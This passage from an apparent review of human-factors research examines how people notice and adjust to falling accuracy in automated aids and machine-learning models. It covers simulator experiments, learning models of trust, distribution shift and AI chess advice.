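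Tan and colleagues summarise the results by the size of drop that half of people would report. After 100 screens, this was 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for one that started at 90%. The figure for the less accurate aid is low partly because people often reported drops that hadn't happened. Tan and colleagues suggest that people used to a very accurate aid tend to dismiss early errors as chance, which may also contribute to the difference.

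People using the more accurate aid were better at telling a 5-point drop from no drop. Their chance of reporting a failure rose from 9% with no drop to 55% with the drop, compared with a rise from 31% to 68% for the other aid. This is probably because five extra errors in 100 are easier to notice when an aid usually makes 10 than when it usually makes 25. A good record can therefore make a drop easier to see, as long as people keep checking. Participants in this experiment had to check every screen, which a user who has come to trust an aid may not do.

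People decided even more quickly in a virtual-reality experiment, and they were often wrong. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a simulated robot arm sort objects into two bins with 25%, 50% or 75% accuracy. Once a student felt sure of the robot's accuracy, the accuracy either changed to another of these levels or stayed the same. The student pressed a button when they noticed a change and again when they felt confident about the new level, then said whether accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

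The students were right about the direction 67% of the time when accuracy had changed by 50 percentage points and 48% of the time when it had changed by 25. When accuracy had not changed, they were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They usually decided after five to seven objects. An ideal observer needs about that many to recognise a fall from 75% to 25%, but about 21 objects to recognise a fall from 75% to 50%. Students who watched for longer tended to be right more often.

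Furuya and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance, so we don't know whether the students would have stopped using a robot they thought had got worse. But the students' mistakes were the opposite of the lag in the ship experiments. A few chance errors can look like a change to someone watching for one, while someone asked for a running estimate may be slow to revise it.

### Failures that are hard to miss

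*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving-simulator study of how 40 people responded to obvious failures of automation. The automation let them watch videos on a tablet, although they remained responsible for safety. Each person did three drives of about 15 minutes. In the last drive, the automation failed twice, swerving into the next lane, and each failure lasted about 20 seconds. The failures came near the start of the drive for half the drivers and towards the end for the others. Drivers rated their trust eight times during each drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they watched the road.

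Drivers' trust fell at once. Among those who met the failures early, it recovered fully before the end of the drive. These drivers also watched the road more after the failures began, and went back to the videos once the car was driving normally again. Their behaviour followed the car's performance more closely than their trust did, since trust took longer to rebuild.

Drivers also responded to milder signs of trouble. In an earlier drive with heavy rain, slight swerves within the lane and a threatened loss of pay, they spent 27% of the time looking at the videos, compared with 42% in good conditions. They also took manual control more than twice as often. The researchers changed all three factors together, so the swerves may account for only part of the difference.

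The officers of the Royal Majesty reacted in much the same way when their GPS position jumped about. Neither case shows what people do about a lasting drop in accuracy, because the failures were short and it was easy to tell when they had ended.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, also found a change in behaviour when people controlled a robot that became unreliable for part of each run. The unreliable periods affected people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between the robot's autonomous modes. However, their trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

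It is less clear whether failures do more damage early or late in a session. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with an alarm that warned of deer. They had to hold down the space bar to see the view ahead, and they couldn't do a separate steering task while holding it. The alarm was right in 95.4% of the 240 fifteen-second periods. Its errors were spread over the hour for some people and concentrated in the first or second half for others. With ten errors in one half, it would be about 92% accurate in that half and close to 100% in the other.

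At the end of the hour, people who had seen the alarm's errors more recently rated it lower for trust and accuracy, although everyone had seen the same number of errors. Their lower ratings were wrong as a judgement of the whole hour but reasonable for deciding whether to rely on the alarm in the next few minutes. Sanchez also found that older and younger adults both adjusted their checking to the kinds of error the alarm made, but older adults took longer.

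Ebinger and colleagues argue that results like these depend on when researchers measure trust. They describe one earlier study that measured trust at the end and found late failures more damaging, and another that added up ratings during the session and found early failures more damaging. In the second study, the total probably reflected the slow recovery from early failures, but the session ended before late failures could lower it as much. When Ebinger and colleagues compared ratings from just before and just after the failure, trust had fallen by 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, which was not a significant difference.

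### Distrust that outlasts the drop

In the ship experiments, people who had experienced a period of low accuracy gave lower estimates of the aid's accuracy once it had recovered. Some of this caution makes sense, since an aid that has failed once may fail again. But the students in the third experiment had 80 decisions at 90% accuracy in which to revise their estimates. An ideal observer would need about 26 decisions to recognise a recovery from 70% to 90%, and about eight to recognise one from 50%.

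Lasting distrust can do more harm than never adjusting at all. Take someone who is right 70% of the time alone and whose aid falls from 90% to 50% for 40 decisions, then returns to 90% for 80. There are three simple ways to respond:

| Response | Errors in the 40 bad decisions | Errors in the 80 good decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid throughout | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Ignore the aid from the drop onwards | 12 | 24 | 36 |
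| Ignore the aid during the drop, then follow it again | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A person who stops relying on the aid as soon as its accuracy falls, and never relies on it again, makes the most errors if the accuracy later recovers but would make the fewest if it stayed at 50%.

The colour experiments also suggest that an aid that is very inaccurate at first can cause lasting distrust, while a moderately inaccurate one may not. In the original version, the aid's accuracy began at 50%. Trust kept falling as accuracy improved, and did not rise even when the aid was right every time. In a later group, accuracy began at 70%, and trust rose until accuracy reached 100%, then levelled off.

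One reason may be that people react more strongly to errors than to successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which people tried to recognise images with an aid's help and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. Failures changed their trust more than successes did. If, for example, each error lowered trust by 6 points and each right answer raised it by 1, trust would rise with an aid that was right 90% of the time but fall with one that was right 80% of the time. Trust would keep falling even while an aid improved from 50% to 80%.

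That doesn't explain why trust stayed low when the aid stopped making errors altogether. But the participants in that experiment got no feedback. Someone who is right on 70% of the pictures would disagree with a perfect aid on the other 30%, and without feedback could easily blame the aid for their own mistakes.

The drivers' trust recovered in minutes, perhaps because the failures were brief. Students whose aid fell to 30% accuracy saw 28 errors in 40 decisions, which is much stronger evidence that something might be wrong with the aid. Drivers can also see that the trouble is over when the car stops swerving, whereas an aid that has returned to 90% accuracy still makes an error about once every ten decisions.

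### Why the results differ

The main results that bear on adjustment look like this:

| Study and measure | Change in accuracy | Feedback | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues, estimates of accuracy | Sudden, lasting 40 decisions or more | After every decision | Adjusted slowly and incompletely, and stayed wary after the aid recovered |
| Holland and colleagues, trust | Gradual | None | Did not adjust |
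| Holland and colleagues, switching | Gradual | None | Adjusted partly |
| Holland and Neyedli, trust | Gradual | After every decision | Did not adjust |
| Ebinger and colleagues, trust and watching the road | Sudden, lasting about 20 seconds | The swerve itself | Adjusted at once, then recovered |

Feedback alone can't explain these differences. The students in the ship experiments and the participants in the last colour experiment all saw the right answer after every decision, but only the students adjusted. These experiments differed in how quickly accuracy fell and in what the researchers asked, and nobody has varied these separately to find out how much each matters.

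The speed of the change could well matter a great deal. In the colour experiments, each 10-point drop in accuracy was hard to detect before the next one. An ideal observer would need about 106 pictures to recognise a fall from 80% to 70%, but each block had only 50. A gradual decline is therefore much easier to miss for someone who keeps updating their idea of what is normal. Comparing the aid with how it had been a few minutes earlier, they might never find enough evidence of a decline, whereas someone who remembered its perfect first block could recognise the change at the first error.

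The question participants answer also matters. In the colour experiments, they rated their agreement with a statement such as "I can trust the automated system", rather than estimating how often the system was right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, an error by the aid reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and a correct recommendation increased trust more when the person had answered wrongly without the aid. So two people who see the same aid make the same errors can come to trust it differently because their own performance differed.

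After every decision, the students in the ship experiments saw whether the aid's last answer was right and then immediately had to predict its next one. This may have kept their attention on its accuracy. Most users of a real aid never have to make such predictions, so they may adjust even more slowly than the students did.

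## How do people learn that an aid has become less accurate?

The students who sorted ships with an aid of changing accuracy lowered their estimates of its accuracy after a drop, but too slowly and not far enough. To find out how students formed these estimates, Strickland and colleagues fitted several possible rules to the answers of 240 students. The rules lead to different predictions about what happens when an aid gets worse after a long good record, as the Royal Majesty's GPS did.

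### The rival models

One model is a Bayesian learner who assumes that the aid's accuracy never changes. This learner counts the aid's right and wrong answers, giving old and recent cases equal weight. If the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats all levels of accuracy as equally likely, the estimated accuracy is the number of right answers plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two.

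The *delta rule* needs no count. After each case, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With an estimate of 80% and a learning rate of 0.1, an error lowers the estimate by 8 points to 72%, and a correct answer raises it by 2 points to 82%. Each new case also reduces the weight of all earlier ones.

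In a two-speed version, the person keeps two such estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. They normally use the slow estimate, but when the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that something has changed, they use the fast one.

*Memory-sampling* models assume that people recall past cases when asked, rather than keeping a running estimate. In one version, they recall a single case, most likely a recent one. In another, they use either the latest case or the average of all cases. In a third, they recall times when the aid's last few answers followed the same pattern as now, and expect the same thing to come next.

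The last type is stepwise. People keep their estimate of the aid's accuracy until the evidence against it is strong, an approach that psychologist Randy Gallistel and his colleagues summed up as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". They then decide whether the accuracy has changed, and if they decide it has, they disregard everything from before the change. They may later decide that there was no change and use the older cases again.

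### Which model fits best

Strickland and colleagues scored each model on how closely it matched the students' estimates, with a penalty for complexity. The two-speed rule had the best overall score in seven of the eight conditions. Memory sampling had the best score in the eighth, but only because one student answered in an unusual way.

The ordinary delta rule came second in most conditions. Its weakness was its single learning rate. The students' estimates jumped after each of the aid's answers, which requires a high rate, but also followed the aid's accuracy gradually over many cases, which requires a low one.

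For 83% of students, one model clearly beat all the others. The table shows how these students divided up, with the lowest and highest share across the eight conditions:

| Model | Share of students it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 17–48% |
| Ordinary delta rule | 5–22% |
| Stepwise change detection | 4–37% |
| Sampling one memory, usually recent | 0–26% |
| Sampling the latest case or the average | 0–17% |
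| Bayesian with fixed accuracy | 0–9% |
| Sampling by matching patterns | 0–4% |
| No learning at all | 4–47% |

The two-speed rule was the best model for fewer than half of these students in every condition, so it describes the group better than it describes a typical student. The share who didn't seem to learn at all was highest (47%) when the aid's accuracy fell only from 90% to 70% before recovering. That aid was 90% accurate for all but 40 decisions, so students who ignored the drop were not far off in their estimates. When accuracy fell to 30%, only 4% showed no learning.

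The researchers had fixed the number of right answers in each small block, so a right answer made the next one slightly less likely to be right. The pattern-matching model failed because students expected the opposite. They had therefore not learned from the aid's behaviour to give its latest answer the weight they did, although this habit would help them if its accuracy really fell.

The result may also depend on how researchers ask for estimates. In this experiment the slider reset to 50% each time, so students had to move it even to repeat their last estimate. In Gallistel's experiments it stayed where the person had left it, and other researchers have argued that this discouraged small adjustments and made learning look more stepwise than it was.

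### A fall from 90% to 50%

Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the person using it sees whether each answer is right. If that person follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, a typical slow rate in Strickland's results, their estimate of the aid's accuracy moves, on average, 3% of the remaining distance towards 50% with each case. After 40 cases, about 30% (0.97⁴⁰) of the original 40-point gap remains, so the expected estimate is about 62%.

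Suppose an aid is right in 90 of its first 100 cases but in only 20 of the next 40. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and assumes that the aid's accuracy is fixed will estimate it at (90 + 20 + 1) / (100 + 40 + 2), or 78%. If the aid had been right in 900 of 1,000 earlier cases, the estimate would still be 88%.

It also matters how long each learner's estimate of the aid's accuracy takes to fall to 70%. Someone who is right 70% of the time without the aid, and who goes by this estimate, should stop following the aid at that point.

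| Learner | Expected estimate after 40 cases | Cases until it reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, rate 0.35 | 50% | 2 |
| Delta rule, rate 0.03 | 62% | 23 |
| Bayesian, 100 earlier cases | 78% | 98 |
| Bayesian, 1,000 earlier cases | 88% | 998 |

To adjust its estimate, this Bayesian needs about as many bad cases as there were good ones. Its calculation would be correct if the aid's accuracy never changed, but here it does change. A learning rate of 0.35 gives the quickest adjustment but makes the estimate very unstable. Even if the aid stays 90% accurate, one error would lower an estimate of 90% to 59%.

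### Why a small drop may not trigger fast learning

A person who keeps two estimates of the aid's accuracy could in principle use a stable one in normal times and a fast-changing one after accuracy drops. Whether this works depends on the threshold for switching, which averaged about 30 percentage points in most of Strickland's conditions.

With learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, the average gap between the two estimates peaks about seven cases after a drop in accuracy, at roughly three quarters of the drop's size. The peak is about 8 points if accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, 15 points if it falls to 70%, and 30 points if it falls to 50%. Even the fall to 50% only just brings the average gap to the threshold.

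In practice the gap varies a lot by chance, and a cluster of errors can push it past 30 points. If both of a person's estimates start at 90%, one error isn't quite enough to do this, but a second error within the next three cases is. Errors that follow another this closely make up about 3% of cases when the aid is 90% accurate, 10% when it is 80% accurate, and 44% when it is 50% accurate. So after a small drop in accuracy, the person will use the slow estimate most of the time.

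The switch may not last long either. Suppose the aid is wrong, right, wrong and right in the first four cases after a drop. The person's estimates would be 87%, 88%, 47% and 86%. The second error makes the person switch to the fast estimate, but the next right answer brings the two estimates close enough that the person switches back. They might reject the aid's advice once and then follow it again.

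These figures use average learning rates and thresholds, and individual students differed. After a small drop in accuracy, slow learning leaves the estimate only slightly too high. Forty cases after a fall from 90% to 80%, the estimate would be about 83%. That error still matters to someone who is right 82% of the time alone, because they would keep following the aid when they should override it.

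### Estimates that stay put

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person had ten cases of each kind. After every case, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

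On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as a Bayesian learner's would have. Estimates that changed at all moved nearly as far as the Bayesian's. The average was low because many people repeated their previous answer while a minority made sizeable changes, rather than because everyone adjusted a little. But leaving out the unchanged estimates is bound to make learning look stronger, and Biswas and colleagues don't claim that people who moved their estimates were reasoning like Bayesians.

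A person may also have learned something even if the estimate they report doesn't change. Someone who expects the AI to be right 90% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.03 would raise their estimate by only 0.3 percentage points after a right answer, which few people would bother to report. After an error, they would lower it by 2.7 points, which they might also round away.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because some people never changed their estimate during a task. Biswas and colleagues compared these people with everyone else. At the start, both groups' estimates were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of the task's 30 cases, the average error had fallen to 21 points among people who sometimes changed their estimate. It had not fallen among those who never did, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising.

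People were more likely to change their estimate of the AI after a surprising outcome, but less likely to do so if they already thought highly of it. If this also holds when a dependable aid becomes less accurate, its users may need to see several errors before they revise their estimate at all.

Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of learning. A model with no learning fitted best most often, in 36% of the task records they could classify. But when they tested their method on simulated people who followed known rules for ten cases, it correctly identified the no-learning rule only 60% of the time, and some other rules only 4% of the time. Ten cases are enough to show that many estimates don't change, but too few to identify how a particular person learns.

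### Trust after a single success or failure

Trust ratings also change after each case, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured by how much. Its 75 participants did an image recognition task. They answered before and after seeing the aid's advice, then learned whether their final answer was right. Because there were only two possible answers, they could also tell whether the aid was right. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, depending on the participant, and participants rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

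| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure changed trust about three times as much as a success. The delta rule produces this pattern without any special sensitivity to failure. Someone who trusts an aid expects it to be right, so an error differs more from what they expect than a right answer does. If trust is at 75 and the learning rate is 0.05, an error lowers trust by 3.75 points and a right answer raises it by 1.25. These figures nearly match the changes for people whose own answers were right throughout.

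The delta rule can't so easily explain why the same mistake by the aid reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. The rule also implies that errors should reduce trust more when trust is higher, as it was with the more accurate aids, but the size of the changes in trust did not differ significantly between the three levels of accuracy.

For people who answer correctly themselves, these changes cancel out when the aid is right about 76% of the time. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 70% and the changes stayed the same size, trust would fall by only about a quarter of a point per case, or 11 points over 40 cases. If accuracy fell to 50%, trust would fall by about 50 points over 40 cases. The aids in this experiment had constant accuracy, so nobody has checked whether people would react this way to a drop.

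### Does a longer good record slow people down?

A Bayesian learner who assumes that the aid's accuracy is fixed adjusts ten times more slowly after a record ten times as long. Under the delta rule, the length of the record makes hardly any difference once the estimate has settled. Someone who initially estimates the aid's accuracy at 50% and has a learning rate of 0.03 would raise that estimate to 88% after 100 cases with a 90% accurate aid, and to 90% after 1,000. If the aid's accuracy then fell, the two estimates would be within a point of each other after 40 more cases.

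Stepwise learning may fall in between, because in this model people also learn how often an aid's accuracy changes. If ten times as many uneventful cases make a change seem a tenth as likely, people will need evidence ten times as strong to believe that one has happened. For a fall from 90% to 50%, getting that stronger evidence takes only about five more cases, according to the ideal-observer calculation.

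Parasuraman and Manzey's account of learned carelessness also predicts that a longer good record delays adjustment, but here because people stop checking and so see fewer of the aid's errors. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people good records of different lengths before a lasting drop in accuracy, and showing the outcome of every case to only half of them. A Bayesian who assumes fixed accuracy would adjust more slowly after a long record even if shown every outcome. If carelessness is the cause, the length of the record should matter mainly to people who have to check for themselves.

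The spacecraft experiment that Reichenbach and colleagues described compared the effects of five and 20 correct diagnoses before the aid's first error. This comparison concerns only that first error, so it doesn't show how quickly people adjust when errors continue.

The trust ratings from that experiment do count against the fixed-accuracy Bayesian. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses trusted the aid slightly less after its first failure than they had at the start of the session. After 20 right answers out of 21, a Bayesian's estimate of the aid's accuracy would be lower than at the start only if it had started above 95%. A single failure therefore seems to have cancelled all the trust the students had gained from 20 successes, although a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy.

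Tan and colleagues varied how good the aid's record was but not how long it lasted. There is little evidence from longer use, and it suggests that people become careless. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, concluded that extensive experience with a highly reliable system, along with more complex tasks, may severely impair people's ability to monitor for unanticipated states. This concerns noticing a problem, which happens before a person changes their estimate of the aid's accuracy.

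Strickland and colleagues note that adjusting quickly would help someone whose aid was hit by a cyberattack after working well for a long time. But the students they tested made at most 160 decisions. The researchers suspect that experts who have used an aid for a long time grow confident in their estimate of its accuracy and stop updating that estimate unless something striking happens, as in the stepwise model. If so, the delta rule could describe new users well but users with years of experience badly.

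### When people can't see the outcome

All these learning rules depend on feedback about whether the aid was right. The students in the ship experiments saw the answer after every decision, but the officers of the Royal Majesty got no such feedback after their hourly fixes. How people treat cases whose outcomes they never learn can matter more than their learning rate.

Someone who checks one case in ten at random and ignores the other nine will learn the aid's accuracy correctly, but ten times more slowly, as the ideal observer would. If they instead count every unchecked case as a success, they will see only a tenth of the aid's errors. An aid that is 90% accurate will then seem 99% accurate, and after it falls to 50%, it will seem 95% accurate. Using the aid for longer won't correct this estimate, and a faster learning rate will only make them reach it sooner.

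People might also judge the aid by how often it agrees with them. Agreement gives them some evidence of the aid's accuracy, but in the suitcase example a 40-point drop in accuracy lowers agreement by only 16 points.

People find it harder to learn that an aid has become less accurate when they have other work to do. The students in Strickland's study had only one task, and the researchers suggest that busy people may in effect stop learning about an aid and rely on their earlier opinion of it.

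Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, modelled what people do when working with automation, rather than how accurate they think it is. Their model is a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. In their account, operators learn not to respond when automation is handling a task, and their learning has to be shared among all the tasks they are doing.

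The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of task complexity and of variable automation reliability, and the improvement in monitoring when operators get manual control back from time to time. Researchers already knew about these effects, so reproducing them is weaker evidence for the model than a successful new prediction would be.

If Farrell and Lewandowsky are right, learning that an aid has become less accurate may not be enough to change what people do. An operator could lower their estimate of the aid's accuracy after seeing a few errors and still fail to act the next time it misses something, because they have lost the habit of responding. To test this, researchers would have to record people's estimates and responses over the same period after a lasting drop in accuracy.

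## Do people notice when a machine-learning aid meets unfamiliar data?

A machine-learning model can become less accurate without anything breaking, because the patterns it learned from past cases may not hold for the cases it is used on later. Researchers call this difference between old and new cases *distribution shift*. Unlike with a loose cable, users may be able to see that a case is unusual, even if they never learn whether the model got it right.

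### How a model stays confident

Suppose a court uses a model to predict whether defendants released before trial will comply with the terms of their release, and the model was trained only on people aged 25 or over. In that group, 80% of defendants with no earlier arrests complied. Among 19-year-olds with no earlier arrests, only 55% do, perhaps because a clean record means less when a person has had little time to be arrested. The model applies the pattern it learned from older defendants, so it predicts with 80% confidence that a 19-year-old with no earlier arrests will comply, and it is right only 55% of the time.

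The confidence stays high because it comes from the same training cases as the prediction. A score of 80% means about 80% of similar cases in the training data turned out that way. The calculation doesn't compare the defendant's age with the ages in the training data, but developers can add a separate check that does. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that health models failed on data unlike their training data, but that existing methods could tell the two kinds of data apart with high accuracy.

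In the court example, the mix of defendants changes but the relation between age, record and behaviour stays the same. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues call this *covariate shift* in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. The relation itself can also change, which is known as *concept shift*. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples, and warns that such changes can be hard to spot. A judge can see that a defendant is unusually young. But if the court started sending text messages to remind people of their hearings, defendants would look the same, and a judge could tell only from the outcomes that the model was out of date.

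*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, although overall they gave its predictions too little weight. The experiment was about how to divide work between people and AI, not about a drop in accuracy. If people behave the same way after a distribution shift, they will make less effort to check the model's confident errors.

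### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, made almost exactly the comparison in the court example. They took the records of 40,551 American defendants, trained a simple model on some of those aged 25 or over, and tested it on both older and younger people. They did the same with a second set of 7,214 defendants, this time dividing them at age 26 and predicting who would reoffend within two years. In a third task, a model predicted which of five professions a person had from a short biography. They trained that model on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

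For each task, 1,296 online workers judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Half of them saw the model's prediction for each case and half did not. One group had no help from the model at any point, which shows how well people did alone:

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
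| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model roughly 10 percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less with its wrong predictions about young defendants in all six groups in the release task and in three of the six in the reoffending task. With the biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases, usually by less than 2 points.

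Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. But agreement also fell among people who did not see the model's predictions during the test. They can't have been relying on those predictions less, so their judgements of young defendants must have differed from the model's more often. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly in all three groups that did not see the predictions, but in only one of the three that did. If people had grown wary of the predictions, we would expect the opposite.

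Comparing people who saw a wrong prediction with people who did not is more informative. In the task using short biographies, all three groups that saw the model's predictions made the same errors as the model significantly more often than the three groups that didn't. Most comparisons in the release task showed the same result for young defendants. Seeing the model's predictions therefore still led people to repeat its mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

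Whether this was over-reliance depends on how well people would have done alone. With the short biographies, the model was still 8 points more accurate than unaided people, and most groups that saw its predictions did better than those that didn't, so people were right to follow it. With young defendants, the model and the unaided workers were about equally accurate, so it made little difference whether people followed the model or their own judgment.

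The biographies also show that cases unfamiliar to a model need not be hard for people, since unaided workers were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that workers turned to the model because short texts left them unsure of their own answers. That may be true, but workers who ignored the model would also have agreed with its right answers more often on the short biographies, because more of their own answers would have been right.

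Agreement with the model moved in different directions in different tasks, which doesn't fit the idea that people trust a model to the same extent wherever it is used. But the experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar cases within a single session of 20. None of the workers had spent months using the model on familiar cases before seeing unfamiliar ones, so the results don't show how people respond to a drop in accuracy over time.

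In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift more directly. They found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar, although the model was less accurate on such data. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, calls this result surprising.

People may still be right to follow the model on unfamiliar cases, which can be harder for people too. If people's accuracy falls further than the model's, they have more reason to follow it than before.

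When a model predicts a number, people can partly follow the prediction, and they can err by adjusting it too little. *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesizes that people adjust predictions by similar amounts in ordinary and unusual cases, when they should adjust more in the unusual ones. For example, a shop's sales forecast might be 5 units too high on a normal day and 40 too high on a public holiday. If the manager always subtracts 10, the forecast will be 5 too low on the normal day, which is no better, and still 30 too high on the holiday.

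### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People often have to decide how far to rely on a model without knowing how accurate it is. A college that rejects an applicant, for example, never finds out how that student would have done. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people base that decision on how often the model's predictions match their own.

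Their participants read 22 facts about a couple on a speed date and predicted whether one of the two would want to see the other again. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. For the first 20 dates, the researchers chose cases where people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had agreed, though the majority was sometimes wrong. The model gave the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group. Participants never learned which answers were right. The researchers then used ten more dates to measure how willing people were to follow the model.

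People relied on the model significantly more or less depending on how often it had agreed with them. In a second experiment, after the first 20 dates, the researchers told some participants that the model had been right 50% of the time and others that it had been right 80% of the time. Reliance then depended mainly on this figure, and the earlier agreement no longer mattered much. A third experiment varied people's confidence in their own answers. When the model disagreed with them on cases where they felt sure, they relied on it less, but only if most of their agreement with it had also come on such cases.

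It makes sense to give more weight to cases where people feel sure, as long as their confidence is justified. In the suitcase example, a fall in the aid's accuracy from 90% to 50% lowered agreement by only 16 percentage points. If the person were right 95% of the time, as they might be on questions they feel sure of, agreement would fall by 36 points, which is much easier to notice. The method fails if the aid has become worse only at hard questions, because agreement on the easy ones will stay the same.

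A person and a model can agree more often after the model gets worse. Suppose a person is right about 80% of the questions they feel sure of. A model that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors will agree with them on 74% of those questions. If the developers then retrain the model on people's judgements and it picks up exactly this person's mistakes, its accuracy will fall to 80% and it will agree with them every time. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own weaknesses may over-rely on a model that shares them and neglect one that could have corrected them.

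Users may also be given an official accuracy figure. Developers normally calculate it on data held back from training, which resemble the training data, so it can be badly wrong after a shift. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust was affected by both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed in use, and that the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what they observed. The researchers measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's.

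This is encouraging for users who see outcomes, since experience can change the impression they got from the label. Users who don't see outcomes have only the label and their own disagreements with the model. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants who were given an accuracy figure largely relied on it instead of on their agreement with the model. That figure was up to date, but if an old one has the same effect, it could lead people to disregard disagreements that should have warned them.

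These are early results, and none of the experiments had people use an aid while its accuracy fell. The models were also simple; the one in the biography task added up weights for individual words. Today's language models have learned from a vast range of text, and no user could identify their familiar cases with a rule as clear as "aged 25 or over". This probably makes unfamiliar cases harder to recognise in advance and leaves users more dependent on seeing errors.

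### A chess adviser that got worse

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser's accuracy fell during use for some participants. The 100 participants solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move by themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. In one group, the AI's accuracy was 80% for the first 20 puzzles and 20% for the last ten. In another, it rose from 20% to 80%.

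Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the results. This is how often people in the group with the worsening AI made a good final move:

| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 70% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 21% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 33% |

The moves people chose before seeing the suggestion showed no comparable change, so the AI's bad suggestions caused the collapse, not harder puzzles. In the first five puzzles after the AI's accuracy dropped, people did about as well as if they had taken every suggestion.

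That alone doesn't show that they were slow to react, because even an ideal observer who saw each result would need about five puzzles to gather 20-to-1 evidence that accuracy had fallen from 80% to 20%. The next five puzzles are a better test, because by then the evidence was strong. People improved by 12 percentage points but remained far below their earlier level.

Shaoshan Liu also calculated how many people recovered. Of the 48 whose earlier scores were high enough for a meaningful comparison, only four got back to 90% of their own earlier level. This standard is useful for measuring how much performance suffers when an AI fails, but it is too strict as a test of over-reliance because people had earned their earlier scores with a good adviser's help. A weak player who noticed the drop at once and ignored the AI would still have done much worse than before. Ten puzzles are also too few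 to tell where people's performance would have settled.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that poor suggestions lowered chess players' confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's moves. This suggests why people might keep following a bad adviser. In related work, designers' self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether for better or worse. The designers also tended to draw the wrong lessons from feedback.

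This matters because people tend to follow an aid when they think it is more accurate than they are, as the students in the ship experiments did. Suppose a player believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they themselves are right 60% of the time. After a run of bad suggestions, they lower their estimate for the AI to 45% and their estimate for themselves to 40%. They have noticed that the AI is much worse, but they keep following it because they still think it is more accurate than they are.

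### Wrong answers mixed in with right ones

Most recent experiments on wrong AI advice use an aid whose accuracy stays the same while researchers insert some wrong answers. Shaoshan Liu reanalysed several of these too. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the effect of the wrong answers is clear:

| Task | Participants | Right before seeing wrong advice | Right afterwards |
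|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 non-experts | 51% | 34% |
| Dermatology | 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field | 51% | 44% |
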